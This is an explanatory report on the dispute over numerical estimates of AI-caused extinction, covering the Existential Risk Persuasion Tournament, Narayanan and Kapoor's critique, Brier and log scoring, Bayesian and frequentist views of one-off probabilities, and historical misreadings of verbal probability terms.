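# Defenses of numerical AI risk estimates drawn from forecasting practice

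## The dispute over numerical AI risk estimates, and how forecasts are scored

An AI catastrophe estimate is a stated probability that artificial intelligence will cause human extinction, or a disaster of comparable scale, by a given date. People in the AI industry often call it "p(doom)", short for "probability of doom". Forecasters, heads of AI laboratories and academic researchers have published estimates ranging from a small fraction of 1% to well above 50%. Critics say that these numbers are guesses, that nobody has a track record of predicting extinctions, and that expressing a guess as a percentage makes it look better founded than it is.

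The dispute reached a wide public in September 2026, when a senior researcher at the AI company Anthropic put the chance that AI kills all humans at more than 10%, as CBS News reported in *Anthropic researcher says more than 10% chance AI "could kill all humans"* (2026). Scribner (2026), in *Here's how AI could kill us all*, described the many questions about p(doom) that followed. A week later Shendruk (2026), in *Stop trusting the extinction math*, objected that the 10% "sounds scientific" but has no data behind it. Shendruk also misstated the researcher's time frame, changing "within the next decade" to "by 2030". The error matters because a risk estimate means much less without its original date. The dispute also bears on policy. Sandle (2026), in *AI researchers sound alarm over self-improving systems and catastrophic risk*, reported on a survey in which more than half of the AI researchers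 questioned favoured slowing or stopping frontier AI development.

Two years earlier, the computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor made the fullest statement of the critics' case in *AI existential risk probabilities are too unreliable to inform policy* (2024). Their main evidence was a forecasting tournament that they considered the best exercise of its kind.

### The Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament

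From June to October 2022, the Forecasting Research Institute (FRI), a group that studies how to improve forecasts, ran the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament (XPT). Its 169 participants included 80 superforecasters, people with an exceptional record on short-run questions about world events, and 89 experts on AI, nuclear weapons, biological threats or existential risk in general. In the interview *Ezra Karger on what superforecasters and experts think about existential risks* (Rodriguez and Harris, 2024), Karger, an economist who helps run FRI, recalled that the most cited figures before the tournament came from a table of personal estimates in the philosopher Toby Ord's book *The Precipice*. He said nobody could compare the other published numbers because they referred to very different events, from AI annoying people to AI killing everyone. FRI spent about six months writing definitions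 for the tournament. The question on AI extinction covered any case in which AI causes human extinction or reduces the world's population below 5,000.

Participants made forecasts in four stages. They first worked alone. FRI then put superforecasters and experts in separate teams and asked them to revise their forecasts. In the third stage it merged the teams, so that experts and superforecasters had to argue with one another. In the last stage each team read other teams' forecasts and could revise once more. At every stage participants wrote down their reasons, which came to more than five million words. Everyone answered the core questions about extinction and catastrophe by 2030, 2050 and 2100, along with a random selection of 45 shorter-run questions.

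It is hard to pay forecasters for accuracy on questions that won't be resolved until 2100. According to *The Returns to Science in the Presence of Technological Risk* (2023), FRI promised prizes for accuracy on the questions that resolve in 2024 and 2030, and on some others it rewarded participants for predicting their peers' forecasts. Forecasting researchers call this second method reciprocal scoring. The idea is that a person who cannot know what others will write does best by working out the most defensible answer and expecting others to do the same.

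The median AI expert gave a 3% chance that AI causes human extinction by 2100, and the median superforecaster gave 0.38%. Opinions also varied widely within each group. A quarter of the AI experts answered 0.25% or less, and a quarter answered 12% or more. Among superforecasters, the upper quartile was 1%, and the lower quartile was so close to zero that Narayanan and Kapoor could not distinguish it from zero on the published graph. For an AI catastrophe that kills at least 10% of the world's population within five years, the medians were 12% for AI experts and about 2% for superforecasters. These figures are often confused with another pair, 6% and 1%, which are for extinction from any cause. Karger attributes that pair to AI at one point in the same interview.

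Experts and superforecasters gave nearly the same estimate, about 0.004%, for the risk of extinction from natural causes such as asteroids. Karger takes this as a sign that experts do not exaggerate every small probability. The result is also consistent with the critics' view, because the two groups agree when a frequency can be estimated from the geological record but differ by a factor of eight when it cannot.

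Four months of discussion hardly narrowed that gap. FRI wrote in *Announcing "Forecasting Existential Risks"* that "few minds were changed", even though participants were paid for persuading others. FRI later gathered 22 people from the two ends of the range, whose median estimates of the risk by 2100 were 25% and 0.1%. They each spent perhaps 50 to 100 hours studying the other side's arguments. Karger had the impression that they came to understand one another but still did not converge.

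There are reasons to be cautious about the medians. In comments under the Forecasting Research Institute's (FRI) announcement, readers of the full report pointed out that 51% of the experts dropped out, compared with 19% of the superforecasters. About 42% of the experts had attended a meetup of the effective altruism movement, which has long treated AI risk as a priority, compared with 9% of the superforecasters. The experts who stayed may therefore not be representative of experts in general. The readers also noted that members of the public, in a separate FRI survey, gave extinction estimates about a million times lower when asked for odds ("1 in so many") instead of percentages. An FRI employee replied that the size of the effect had surprised the team, but expected it to be weaker among tournament participants, who had thought about the subject or were used to probabilities. Nobody had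 tested that expectation. Karger acknowledged that "we don't know how to elicit forecasts in low-probability domains."

The XPT figures date from before the release of ChatGPT. Newer ones come from the Forecasting Research Institute's Longitudinal Expert AI Panel, which surveyed AI experts, superforecasters and the public between 19 May and 10 June 2026. In the institute's *Forecasting Major Risks from AI*, the experts' estimates depend on how fast AI improves up to 2030. If progress is slow and AI remains a capable assistant, the median expert puts the chance of an AI catastrophe that kills more than 10% of humanity at 0.08% by 2030, 1% by 2050 and 2% by 2100. If progress is rapid and AI matches or surpasses the best humans at both cognitive and physical tasks, the figures are 1%, 5% and 10%. These are not extinction estimates, so they aren't comparable with the 3% from 2022. A fairer comparison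 is with the AI experts' 12% for a catastrophe of about the same size. The newer figures are no higher than that, even in the rapid scenario, but the panels and the wording differ, so this doesn't show that experts have become less worried.

Respondents to the 2026 survey also estimated the probability of a much smaller disaster, an AI-driven event that kills at least 50 people or does $100 billion of damage by the end of 2050. The median superforecaster gave 70%, the median expert 62% and the public 35%. Superforecasters today are therefore not complacent about AI in general, whatever made those in 2022 so doubtful about extinction.

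### The 2024 argument

Narayanan and Kapoor first point out that stating a probability gives readers no reason to believe it. If they announced an 80% chance that aliens will land within ten years, readers would ask for the evidence. A forecaster can justify an estimate to a sceptic with past cases, a theory, or personal judgment, and Narayanan and Kapoor examine each in turn. This report calls their reasoning, set out below, the 2024 argument.

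1. Most risk estimates extrapolate from a reference class, the set of past cases similar enough to a new one to supply a starting frequency. A car insurer uses accidents among similar drivers. AI extinction has no such class. The extinction of animal species, the industrial revolution and accidents with mass deaths reveal nothing about whether people will build superintelligent AI or lose control of it.
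2. A reliable theory can make up for missing cases. Astronomers have observed thousands of small asteroid impacts, can relate the energy of an impact to its frequency, and so can extrapolate to impacts larger than any on record. AI risk turns on technological progress and governance, and nobody has a comparable theory of those.
3. Without cases or theory, only subjective guesses remain.
4. The guesses differ by orders of magnitude. In the XPT, the upper quartile of the AI experts and the lower quartile of the superforecasters lie at least a factor of 100 apart.
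5. No track record can show whose guess to trust, because AI extinction is unlike anything on which forecasters have proved their skill, because it is a tail risk (very unlikely but very harmful), and because the answer comes too late.
6. Governments should therefore not rest policy on these numbers.

They support the point about tail risks by calculating how many forecasts it would take to expose someone who overstates rare dangers. They add that a state owes its citizens a justification it can explain, and that several pressures push the estimates upward. Reciprocal scoring has produced forecasts about as good as those from ordinary scoring where researchers could check, for instance on the effects of COVID-19 policies, and they concede that it may avoid the long wait for outcomes. But they think it cannot overcome the lack of similar cases or the rarity of the event.

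Narayanan and Kapoor's argument is narrower than many restatements of it. They describe their objection as empirical, saying that these particular estimates are unreliable and lack justification, which could in theory change. They largely agree with the blogger Scott Alexander, who defended assigning probabilities to unique events. They do not object to AI extinction forecasts as academic work or as an aid to companies, and they welcome forecasts of AI milestones and economic effects. They also treat the lack of a reference class as a matter of degree. An election has close precedents, a country's exit from the eurozone has looser ones, and AI extinction has, they think, none worth using. Proving that one-off events can have probabilities therefore does not answer their argument, which depends on two claims: that the judgments behind the numbers contain too little evidence, and that skill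 in forecasting other questions cannot establish that these estimates are reliable.

FRI's researchers concede part of this. Months before the tournament, Karger, Atanasov and Tetlock wrote in *Improving Judgments of Existential Risk* (2022) that ordinary forecasting tournaments are poorly suited to existential risk because feedback on accuracy is slow and good proxies for long-run outcomes are hard to find. The XPT was an attempt to fix the method. In the journal article on its results, *Subjective-probability forecasts of existential risk* (2025), Karger, Rosenberg and colleagues still acknowledged limits on what skilled forecasters can do with "rare or unprecedented events". They disagree with the critics about what follows from these limits. Karger argues that hearings and workshops on AI already assume some level of risk without stating it, and that a written baseline, even a mistaken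 one, lets people say where they disagree.

### Questions, probabilities and scores

A subjective probability is a number from 0 to 1 that expresses how strongly a person expects something, given what they know. Two people with different information can hold different subjective probabilities for the same event without either making a mistake. Checking these numbers against what happens requires a resolvable question, which has a date and criteria that let anyone later say whether the answer was yes or no. "Will AI transform publishing?" is not resolvable because it has no date and no criteria for "transform". A resolvable question from the XPT was when an AI system would have written at least three *New York Times* bestsellers, with a stated limit on human help and a panel to settle doubtful cases.

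Defining a question precisely enough to score forecasts can make the answer less useful for policy. On the forecasting website Metaculus, more than 1,300 forecasters gave a combined 96% probability to "human-machine intelligence parity" before 2040. Narayanan and Kapoor agreed with the 96%, but only because the question's detailed criteria defined parity by performance on graduate exams, which they thought had little relevance to policy.

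Choosing a reference class takes judgment too. Philip Tetlock, the psychologist whose research introduced superforecasters, gave the example of a Greek exit from the euro. No country had left the euro by 2015, so an exit looked unique, but a forecaster could still treat it as a failed negotiation, a state's withdrawal from an international agreement, or a forced currency conversion. Each class would give a different starting frequency. Good forecasters tend to try several classes and then adjust for what is special about the case.

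Some probabilities come from prediction markets, where people trade contracts that pay a fixed sum if an event happens. If a contract that pays $1 trades at 30 cents, the price implies a probability of roughly 30%, and a trader who thinks the true chance is higher can profit by buying. This mechanism fails for extinction because the buyer of a "yes" contract could never collect. The price would therefore be a poor measure of what traders believe.

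Once questions have resolved, a forecaster can be assessed on calibration and discrimination. Calibration is how closely stated probabilities match observed frequencies. Of the events to which a calibrated forecaster gives a 20% chance, about 20% happen. Discrimination is the ability to give higher probabilities to events that happen than to events that do not. A forecaster can have either quality without the other.

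Suppose that Anna and Ben forecast the same five questions, one of which resolves yes. Anna knows that about a fifth of such questions resolve yes, so she gives each one 20%. Ben studies each case. The Brier score, which the meteorologist Glenn Brier proposed in 1950, is the average squared difference between the forecast probability and the outcome (1 for yes, 0 for no), and lower is better. The logarithmic score is the logarithm of the probability that the forecaster gave to the actual outcome. It is never above zero, and closer to zero is better.

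| Question | Outcome | Anna | Squared gap | Log | Ben | Squared gap | Log |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Does the governing party lose the election? | Yes | 20% | 0.64 | −1.609 | 70% | 0.09 | −0.357 |
| Does gold end the year above a set price? | No | 20% | 0.04 | −0.223 | 30% | 0.09 | −0.357 |
| Do mass protests reach the capital? | No | 20% | 0.04 | −0.223 | 20% | 0.04 | −0.223 |
| Does parliament ratify the treaty? | No | 20% | 0.04 | −0.223 | 10% | 0.01 | −0.105 |
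| Does the central bank cut interest rates? | No | 20% | 0.04 | −0.223 | 10% | 0.01 | −0.105 |
| Average | | | 0.160 | −0.500 | | 0.048 | −0.229 |

Anna is perfectly calibrated: she said 20% five times, and one event in five happened. Her forecasts are also useless to anyone who wants to know which of the five to prepare for. Ben wins clearly on both scores. The arithmetic behind this is due to another meteorologist, Allan Murphy, who showed in 1973 that the Brier score splits into three parts:

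Brier score = calibration error − resolution + uncertainty

Resolution measures how far a forecaster's different probabilities sort the questions into groups with different outcomes, which is discrimination in another form. Uncertainty depends only on how often the events happen, here 0.2 × 0.8 = 0.16, and is the same for everyone. Anna has a calibration error of 0 and a resolution of 0, so she scores 0.16. Ben's calibration error is 0.048, worse than hers, but his resolution is 0.16, the most that these questions allow, so he ends at 0.048. (Five questions are far too few to judge anyone's calibration in earnest. Some studies also count the squared gap for "no" alongside the one for "yes", which doubles every Brier score.)

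The two scores differ in how heavily they penalize confident errors. If Ben had given the lost election 1% instead of 70%, his Brier score would have risen to 0.226 and his average logarithmic score would have dropped to −1.079, both worse than Anna's. If he had given it 0%, his Brier score would have risen only slightly further, to 0.23, but his logarithmic score would have fallen to minus infinity, and no later success could have raised it. A forecaster under the logarithmic score therefore never has reason to give 0% to something merely improbable.

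Both rules suit tournaments because a forecaster does best, on average, by reporting an honest belief. For the Brier score, if a person believes that an event has probability *p* and reports *q*, the expected score is *p*(1 − *q*)² + (1 − *p*)*q*². Its derivative with respect to *q* is 2(*q* − *p*), which is zero only when *q* equals *p*, so reporting a probability above or below *p* makes the expected score worse. Statisticians call such rules proper. The guarantee can fail when people compete for rank, as *Modeling Probability Forecasts via Information Diversity* (2014) notes, because a contestant who wants first place and does not mind coming last may gain by reporting a riskier forecast than their honest one.

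Brier scores give very little help in comparing forecasts of AI extinction. If humanity still exists in 2100, a forecast of 3% will score 0.0009 and a forecast of 0.38% will score about 0.00001. If humanity is extinct, nobody will be left to score them. Any case for trusting one number over the other has to rest on the forecaster's record on other questions.

### The Good Judgment Project and the superforecasters

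The best-known evidence that some people forecast better than others comes from a tournament that IARPA, the US intelligence community's research agency, began funding in 2011. Rival research teams recruited forecasters to answer about 100 to 150 questions a year on world affairs, from clashes in the East China Sea to changes of leadership in Russia and Zimbabwe. The teams looked for the best way to combine the forecasters' answers. The Good Judgment Project, which Tetlock led with the psychologist Barbara Mellers and others, won.

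*Forecasting tournaments* (2014) reports that the project's best algorithms for combining forecasts were on the right side of 50% on 86.2% of all daily forecasts. They beat the simple average of a control group, people without training who worked alone, by 60%, and beat the other teams by 40%. The 86.2% figure is less impressive than the other two, because it counts a 51% forecast the same as a 95% one and includes the last days before a question closes, when the answer may be plain. The comparison with the control group means more, because the project randomly assigned its forecasters to different conditions. Training in probability, which included the use of reference classes, improved accuracy, and so did working in teams.

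The project also tracked individuals. After the first year, it named the most accurate 2% superforecasters and grouped them in elite teams. Among thousands of people, some will rank at the top by luck and do worse the next year. Selecting people on one year's results and testing them on the next addresses this problem. *Modeling Probability Forecasts via Information Diversity* analyzed second-year forecasts from superforecasters selected on their first-year results, and called those forecasts likely, "but not guaranteed", to be good. Karger, himself a superforecaster, says that later research supports superforecasters' continued accuracy on short-run questions. Others have since earned the title through similar results.

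Superforecasters therefore earn the title through a strong record on resolvable questions, mostly about politics and economics, with answers due within a year or two. That record made them an attractive comparison group for the XPT, and was enough for Narayanan and Kapoor to say that anyone who gives weight to such estimates should prefer the superforecasters' to the AI experts'. It does not by itself show that they can accurately forecast the risk of extinction by 2100. FRI reported in *What did forecasters get right and wrong* that short-run accuracy on the 38 XPT questions resolved by 2025 was not correlated with views on long-run risk.

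Defenders of AI catastrophe estimates give several answers to the demand for a track record. Some argue from probability theory that a number can coherently describe a person's uncertainty about something that will happen once or never. Defenders also maintain that numbers are clearer than words such as "likely", which one reader takes to mean 55% and another 90%. Even a rough estimate is informative, they argue, if it can distinguish a risk of 1 in 20 from a risk of 1 in 20,000. Trained forecasters have put odds on new kinds of events, including the COVID-19 pandemic and Russia's full-scale invasion of Ukraine, and defenders cite the results as evidence that forecasting skill extends to unfamiliar events. They also note that governments already consider explicit probabilities when making one-off national security decisions. Some infer from decades of comparisons between simple statistical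 rules and expert judgment that a crude number, openly derived, does better than the intuition people would otherwise use.

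## Can an event that happens only once have a probability?

A common objection to probability estimates for AI catastrophe is that they are meaningless. AI will either destroy humanity this century or it won't, and nobody can run the century a thousand times and count how often it does. Narayanan and Kapoor do not go that far, but the objection rests on a serious theory of probability.

### The frequency interpretation

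On the frequency interpretation, a probability is the share of cases in a long series that turn out a certain way. The mathematician Richard von Mises took a very strict version of this view in a 1940 lecture, *On the Foundations of Probability and Statistics*. He defined probability only for a *kollektiv*, an endless series of observations in which the frequency of each result approaches a fixed value. For example, one can follow a large group of healthy men aged 40 and record a 1 for each who reaches his 41st birthday and a 0 for each who does not. The frequency of 1s approaches the probability of surviving the year. The series must also be irregular, so that no system for choosing which cases to bet on would improve a gambler's results.

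On von Mises's view, a man has no probability of survival apart from a series he belongs to. He belongs to many at once (men of 40, miners, men with a heart murmur), each with its own frequency, so von Mises accepted that one event can have several probabilities. An event that belongs to no series has none. For this reason von Mises refused to say how probable it was that Napoleon was a historical person rather than a solar myth, and he would have had to refuse to forecast human extinction too.

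This was partly a decision about vocabulary. Von Mises compared "probability" with "energy", which people use loosely every day without affecting its definition in physics. He accepted that someone can be more or less sure about Napoleon, but denied that the mathematics of probability applied to such cases.

Bayesians, who use probability to measure belief and revise it as evidence comes in, think that it does apply. Their reply has four steps:

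1. A person can expect something more or less strongly even if it will happen only once or never.
2. Betting odds turn these expectations into numbers, and anyone whose numbers break the rules of probability can lose money for certain.
3. Some people's numbers turn out to be accurate across many one-off events, so others can use them just as they would use the odds on a die.
4. A probability of AI extinction is therefore meaningful, and people can use it in making decisions.

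### Belief as betting odds

The Cambridge philosopher Frank Ramsey was one of two people who independently worked out the betting argument. He wrote *Truth and Probability* in 1926, partly to answer the economist John Maynard Keynes, who had argued that most probabilities have no numerical value. Ramsey proposed measuring a belief by the odds at which a person would bet on it. If someone thinks $30 is a fair price for a ticket that pays $100 if an event happens, that price implies a probability of 30%, as it would in a prediction market. Ramsey knew that the method was inexact, since some people dislike betting and a dollar matters more to the poor. Bets on extinction can only be hypothetical, and prediction markets fail for it too.

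The Italian mathematician Bruno de Finetti reached a similar position in a 1931 essay, published in English as *Probabilism* (1989). In one of his examples, a numerologist gives the number 7 a 9/10 chance of coming up in a lottery draw and the number 39 an 8/10 chance. To be consistent, the numerologist must give at least a 7/10 chance to both coming up, because the chance that at least one of them does not come up is at most 1/10 + 2/10 = 3/10.

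Suppose he says 5/10 instead. A bookmaker can then trade with him at his own prices. The bookmaker sells him a $100 ticket on 7 for $90 and a $100 ticket on 39 for $80. The bookmaker then pays him $50 for a ticket that pays $100 if both numbers come up. The numerologist has spent $120 more than he received.

| Result of the draw | He collects | He pays out | Overall |
|---|---|---|---|
| Both 7 and 39 | $200 | $100 | −$20 |
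| Only 7 | $100 | $0 | −$20 |
| Only 39 | $100 | $0 | −$20 |
| Neither | $0 | $0 | −$120 |

He loses in every case. If he had priced the combined ticket at $70, he would have broken even unless neither number came up, an outcome his own odds would have ruled out. Philosophers call a set of bets that guarantees a loss a Dutch book, and they call odds that don't allow one coherent. This argument doesn't require repetition. As *On the Logical Structure of de Finetti's Notion of Event* explains, de Finetti justified probabilities by the coherence of a person's beliefs, without assuming that anything happens more than once.

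But coherence requires very little, as de Finetti freely admitted. Whatever probability a person gives an event, de Finetti wrote, "no experience can prove him right, or wrong". A numerologist who gives the pair 7/10 is coherent, even if his neighbours think he is crazy. De Finetti compared him to someone who calls castor oil the most delicious drink in the world. We may shudder at the claim, but we can't show that it is wrong.

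### Uniqueness as a matter of degree

Even the events that frequentists count are unique if described closely enough, so someone has to judge them alike before counting them. The blog post *von Mises* (2014) points out that two tosses of a coin are different events until someone decides which of their properties matter. De Finetti made the same point about lottery balls, which have different numbers and lie in different places in the urn. People call the balls equally likely because they judge that the numbers don't affect the draw, and because they don't know the positions.

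Mellers, Tetlock and colleagues (2019) describe two views in *Improving the Accuracy of Geopolitical Risk Assessments*. Some writers deny that unique events can have probabilities, while others hold that every event is unique in some way, depending on how one defines the reference class. The Good Judgment Project, for example, asked who would become president of Russia in 2012. That event could happen only once, but it clearly resembled earlier Russian successions and elections under other dominant rulers.

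So being unique does not by itself prevent human extinction from AI from having a probability. But this doesn't answer Narayanan and Kapoor's objection that no other event is similar enough to help estimate that probability.

### Scott Alexander's defense

In 2024, the blogger Scott Alexander restated the Bayesian case in Astral Codex Ten's *In Continued Defense Of Non-Frequentist Probabilities*. Most of the essay is about what a probability is, but he also thinks percentages are clearer than words such as "unlikely", and that even the last digit of a very good forecaster's number adds information.

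Alexander argues that a probability describes the balance between outcomes and leaves open how much evidence lies behind it, although critics often assume that anyone who states one is claiming to know a lot. Alexander gives the example of three coins. The first is fair. The second is biased, but you don't know towards which side. The third may not be a coin. It could be a roulette wheel or a presidential election, with its results sorted into two groups, one of them arbitrarily named "heads". The probability of heads is 50% for all three, although you know a great deal about the first and almost nothing about the third. Ordinary language works the same way. A philosopher who has studied religion for a lifetime and a teenager who has thought about it for two seconds may both say "I'm not sure" when asked whether God exists, and a listener would have to ask how much thought went into the answer.

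Alexander next considers Samotsvety, a team of forecasters with an excellent record. Suppose a client asks Samotsvety whether Congress will impeach Joe Biden, and the team answers 17%. Samotsvety's forecasts are well calibrated. Other good forecasters would arrive at a similar figure, and it would rise or fall sensibly with the news. An oil trader who relied on it would do better in the long run than one who picked numbers at random. If someone insists that the 17% isn't a real probability, Alexander offers to call it a "shmrobability" and use it in exactly the same way.

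This is a good answer to anyone whose objection is to the word "probability". But Alexander then lists his own shmrobability of 20% that AI destroys all humans before 2100 next to the 17%, as though the two were equally well supported. Samotsvety's results on other political questions support the 17%, and nobody has comparable results to support the 20%.

Alexander also denies that people use probabilities as a substitute for reasoning. A probability, he writes, is the output of reasoning, which may be careful or careless. He compares citing the AI researcher Yoshua Bengio's 20% estimate of the chance of an AI catastrophe to mentioning that climatologists believe in global warming. The listener learns that a knowledgeable person finds certain arguments convincing and can then read them, though the citation is not itself an argument.

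Reflective Altruism's *Epistemics (Part 10: The nontrivial probability gambit)* describes a less modest use of these numbers, in which a writer supports a surprising claim by giving it a probability of, say, 1%, and then points out that even 1% matters when the stakes are enormous. The writer has added no evidence, and anyone can invent further disasters and treat them the same way. This is also a mistake on Alexander's account, because a number produced by reasoning can be no better than the reasoning.

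### Does total ignorance mean 50%?

Alexander's weakest claim, near the end of the essay, is that someone with zero knowledge about whether AI could destroy the world should put the probability at 50%. Ben Chugg and Vaden Masrani attacked the idea in *Contra Scott Alexander on Probability*, a June 2024 episode of their podcast Increments. They think it "insane" that 50% should mean both that two outcomes are equally likely and that the speaker has no idea.

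Bayesians can answer part of this complaint. Suppose one coin is fair and another lands on one particular side 80% of the time, but you don't know which side. Each starts with a 50% chance of heads. If each is tossed once and lands heads, the chance of heads on the next toss stays at 50% for the fair coin but rises to 68% for the other. A Bayesian therefore had different beliefs about the two coins from the start, despite giving the same number for both. But someone who hears only "50%" can't tell which kind of coin it describes. Similarly, a government that hears only "10%" for an AI catastrophe can't tell how far the figure would move if next year's evidence were bad, which it needs to know.

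A deeper problem is that ignorance does not determine a particular probability. Alexander relies on the principle of indifference, which gives all outcomes the same probability when there is no reason to favour one over another. The result depends on how one divides up the outcomes, even if the evidence stays the same. If the options are that AI causes human extinction or does not, extinction gets 1/2. If the options are that AI causes extinction, kills a large part of humanity but not everyone, or does neither, extinction gets 1/3.

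Dates raise a similar problem. A person who knows nothing should apparently give 50% to extinction by 2050 and 50% to extinction by 2100. This implies no chance of extinction between 2050 and 2100, but the same person should apparently give that 50% too. The odds are incoherent, and a bookmaker could profit from them as from the numerologist's. Joseph Bertrand found in 1889 that the problem arises even in geometry. The chance that a random chord of a circle is longer than the side of an inscribed equilateral triangle is 1/2, 1/3 or 1/4, depending on what one treats as equally likely.

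The best Bayesian response is to use the principle only where the problem has a real symmetry, as Alexander's third coin does. If somebody assigned the names "heads" and "tails" at random, and one group of results has an unknown probability *p*, then the chance of heads is ½*p* + ½(1 − *p*), which is 1/2 whatever *p* is. The 50% comes from knowing how the names were assigned, not from total ignorance. "AI destroys the world" and "AI does not destroy the world" are not interchangeable names, so no symmetry gives them a probability.

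Alexander's wider case doesn't depend on the 50% claim, since he goes on to say that nobody is actually that ignorant. People know that most technologies don't destroy the world. They also know that AI is more likely to do so than a new way of cracking walnuts, so Alexander concedes that counting technologies isn't enough to give a starting figure. But choosing a reference class is just as hard without the principle of indifference, because someone who starts from past technologies will get a figure close to zero, while someone who starts from species that lost out to more capable competitors will get a much higher one.

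### The demand for measurements

Chugg and Masrani say that they are not defending frequentism, and Masrani's research is on Bayesian methods in machine learning. He distinguishes probabilities based on measurements from those that are not. In *Critical Rationalism and Bayesian Epistemology*, part of an exchange of letters with a Bayesian, Masrani argues that a single future event offers nothing to measure, and that forecasters' track records do not help. Of 37 predictions that Alexander made for 2019 with 80% confidence, 31 came true. Masrani thinks that we learn something about Alexander from this but nothing about the future, and that we could have learned the same from a pub quiz.

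The pub quiz comparison is unconvincing because someone who knows how far to trust their memory of geography may still be poor at judging what a government will do next. Alexander's predictions were also right more often when he was more confident. He was right on 68% of the predictions he made with 60% confidence, about 84% of those at 80%, and 94% of those at 90%. A reader who had seen only his confidence levels would have known which predictions to rely on most, so those levels gave information about the events as well as about Alexander.

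Masrani's argument is stronger when it concerns how much a forecaster's record supports any one number. Chugg and Masrani's episode covers the difference between marginal guarantees, which hold on average over everything a forecaster predicts, and conditional guarantees, which hold for a particular kind of question. A forecaster who gives 20% to each of 100 events, 20 of which happen, is perfectly calibrated overall. But if 10 of 80 political events happened and 10 of 20 technological ones did, the forecaster was too high on politics and far too low on technology, and the overall record would not show either error.

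Masrani also dismisses the betting argument because it describes ideally rational agents and real people are not rational. The argument is meant as a standard for beliefs, though, and contradicting oneself is a mistake however often people do it. The physicist David Deutsch, whom Masrani quotes, objects that it is circular to say rational people should hold certain beliefs because otherwise they would be *likely* to lose bets. That is a fair objection to some accounts of why 17% is a better number than 38%, but it does not apply to the Dutch book, where the loss is certain.

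In *Probabilities Without Measurements*, Masrani raises another objection, which concerns AI more directly. He argues that nobody can know in advance about events that depend on future knowledge, because anyone who could fully predict a discovery would already have made it. He includes superintelligent AI among these events, but not comets or volcanoes. His correspondent replied that this rules out definite predictions but not probabilistic ones. Drug trials support the correspondent, because the success rates of earlier trials give sensible odds for a new trial even though nobody knows what it will find. But those odds depend on a record of many earlier trials, and forecasters of AI extinction have no such record.

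### Keynes on uncertainty

Keynes made the classic case against calculating such odds in a 1937 article defending his *General Theory*. He distinguished the uncertain from the merely improbable, and gave as examples of uncertainty the prospect of a European war, the price of copper twenty years later, and when a new invention would become obsolete. He wrote that "we simply do not know" about these matters, and he thought there was no scientific basis for calculating their probability.

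The usual reply is that people have to act anyway, and their actions reveal what odds they assume. Keynes himself granted that practical people must behave as if they had done the calculation. Alexander illustrated the point with a president who learns that a flying saucer will land within a day. The president has no model of alien visits but will put the military on alert and not the banana plantations, which implies a judgment about what the aliens are more likely to want. Masrani answers that the president needs no probabilities, only a list of options and good criticism of each. But Masrani's reason for leaving the banana plantations alone, "that won't accomplish anything", is itself a judgment of likelihood. The example doesn't show that this judgment must be a number, since the president only needs to think one thing more likely than another.

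The betting argument also doesn't show that a person must settle on a single probability. Someone asked to price a ticket that pays $100 if the event happens can offer to buy it for $2 and to sell it for $20, and refuse any trade in between. Nobody can make a Dutch book against them merely because they refuse those trades, and the natural way to report their belief is a range from 2% to 20%. Some theorists prefer such ranges for poorly understood risks, although de Finetti was mostly critical of them. Ranges preserve much of Keynes's position while still using numbers.

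Keynes's examples also differ in how closely they resemble the questions that the Good Judgment Project later scored. War in Europe began two and a half years after his article, so a question about whether it would start by the end of 1939 would have resembled them more than one about the price of copper in twenty years. Forecasters have shown that they can make useful predictions about some of what Keynes thought incalculable, but AI extinction by 2100 is more like the rest.

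The Bayesian reply therefore refutes the claim that a probability of AI extinction is meaningless, but it gives no reason to believe any particular estimate. A person could coherently hold the superforecasters' median in the XPT, the AI experts' much higher median, or 90%, as long as their other odds fit with it. Choosing among these estimates requires evidence about AI, or evidence that the forecasters are good at questions of this kind.

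## How people misread words such as "likely" and "a fair chance"

Defenders of AI catastrophe estimates often say that numbers communicate better than words. This could be true even if the estimates are poor, because it concerns only whether a listener understands what a speaker believes. The argument has four steps:

1. People who argue about AI policy will express how likely a catastrophe is, in words if not in numbers.
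2. Different people take the same words to mean very different probabilities.
3. People differ much less in how they understand numbers.
4. People who discuss AI risk should therefore use numbers.

Most of the evidence comes from intelligence agencies, which have worried about the problem since the 1950s, and from research on how the public reads reports about climate change.

### Kent and the "serious possibility"

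In March 1951, US intelligence agencies judged that an invasion of Yugoslavia by the Soviet Union's allies that year was "a serious possibility". A few days later, the head of the State Department's planning staff asked Sherman Kent, a member of the board responsible for the estimate, what odds the board had in mind. Kent recalled in *Words of Estimative Probability* that he put his own odds at about 65 to 35 in favour of an attack. This surprised the planner, whose staff had taken the phrase to mean something much less likely. Kent then asked the other board members what odds they had meant. All had agreed to the wording, but their answers ranged from 20% to 80%.

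Kent was troubled that the board had misled its readers, but even more that its members had misunderstood one another. This was their 29th estimate, and he wondered how often they had agreed on the wording while holding different views of how likely an event was.

Kent and a colleague, the lawyer Max Foster, tried to give the words fixed meanings. They began with 11 phrases and attached odds to each, but decided that the evidence could not support such fine distinctions. In their second attempt, they started from the numbers and used only five grades.

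| Phrase | Probability | Margin |
|---|---|---|
| Almost certain | 93% | about 6 points either way |
| Probable | 75% | about 12 points |
| Chances about even | 50% | about 10 points |
| Probably not | 30% | about 10 points |
| Almost certainly not | 7% | about 5 points |

Kent left "possible" off this scale. He wanted analysts to reserve it for important events that were neither certain nor impossible and whose likelihood nobody could estimate, and never to strengthen it with "serious" or "distinct". The first step of the argument therefore has an exception, because someone who finds the evidence on AI extinction too thin for any odds can simply call extinction possible. Kent thought such a judgment could be enough to prompt contingency planning.

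Kent also wrote that readers seldom put up with this answer. If analysts said they could not estimate something, officials asked what they were paid for, or threatened to go to people who knew less. Governments also have to rank risks to decide where to direct money and attention. Narayanan and Kapoor accept that governments must prioritize, and observe that governments don't worry much about alien invasions. Treating alien invasions as a low priority is a judgment of relative likelihood, though it requires no percentage.

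Kent's chart never became official. Some of his colleagues pinned it to their walls and others laughed at it. A group he called the "poets" objected that he was giving language a false precision. Kent disliked their attitude but conceded that many readers are poets too, and will miss a word's exact meaning however carefully the writer defines it.

### A "fair chance" at the Bay of Pigs

The most famous misreading comes from the Bay of Pigs invasion. In 1961, President John F. Kennedy asked the Joint Chiefs of Staff, the heads of the US armed services, to evaluate a CIA plan to land Cuban exiles in Cuba and overthrow Fidel Castro. The Chiefs privately put the chance of success at about 30%, according to *The Value of Precision in Probability Assessment* by Friedman, Baker and colleagues, but their written report gave the plan only "a fair chance". Brigadier General David Gray, who wrote the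 report, said he expected readers to take this as "not too good". Kennedy thought it meant the odds were favourable. The invasion failed, and in 1977 Gray was still troubled that he had not insisted on using numbers.

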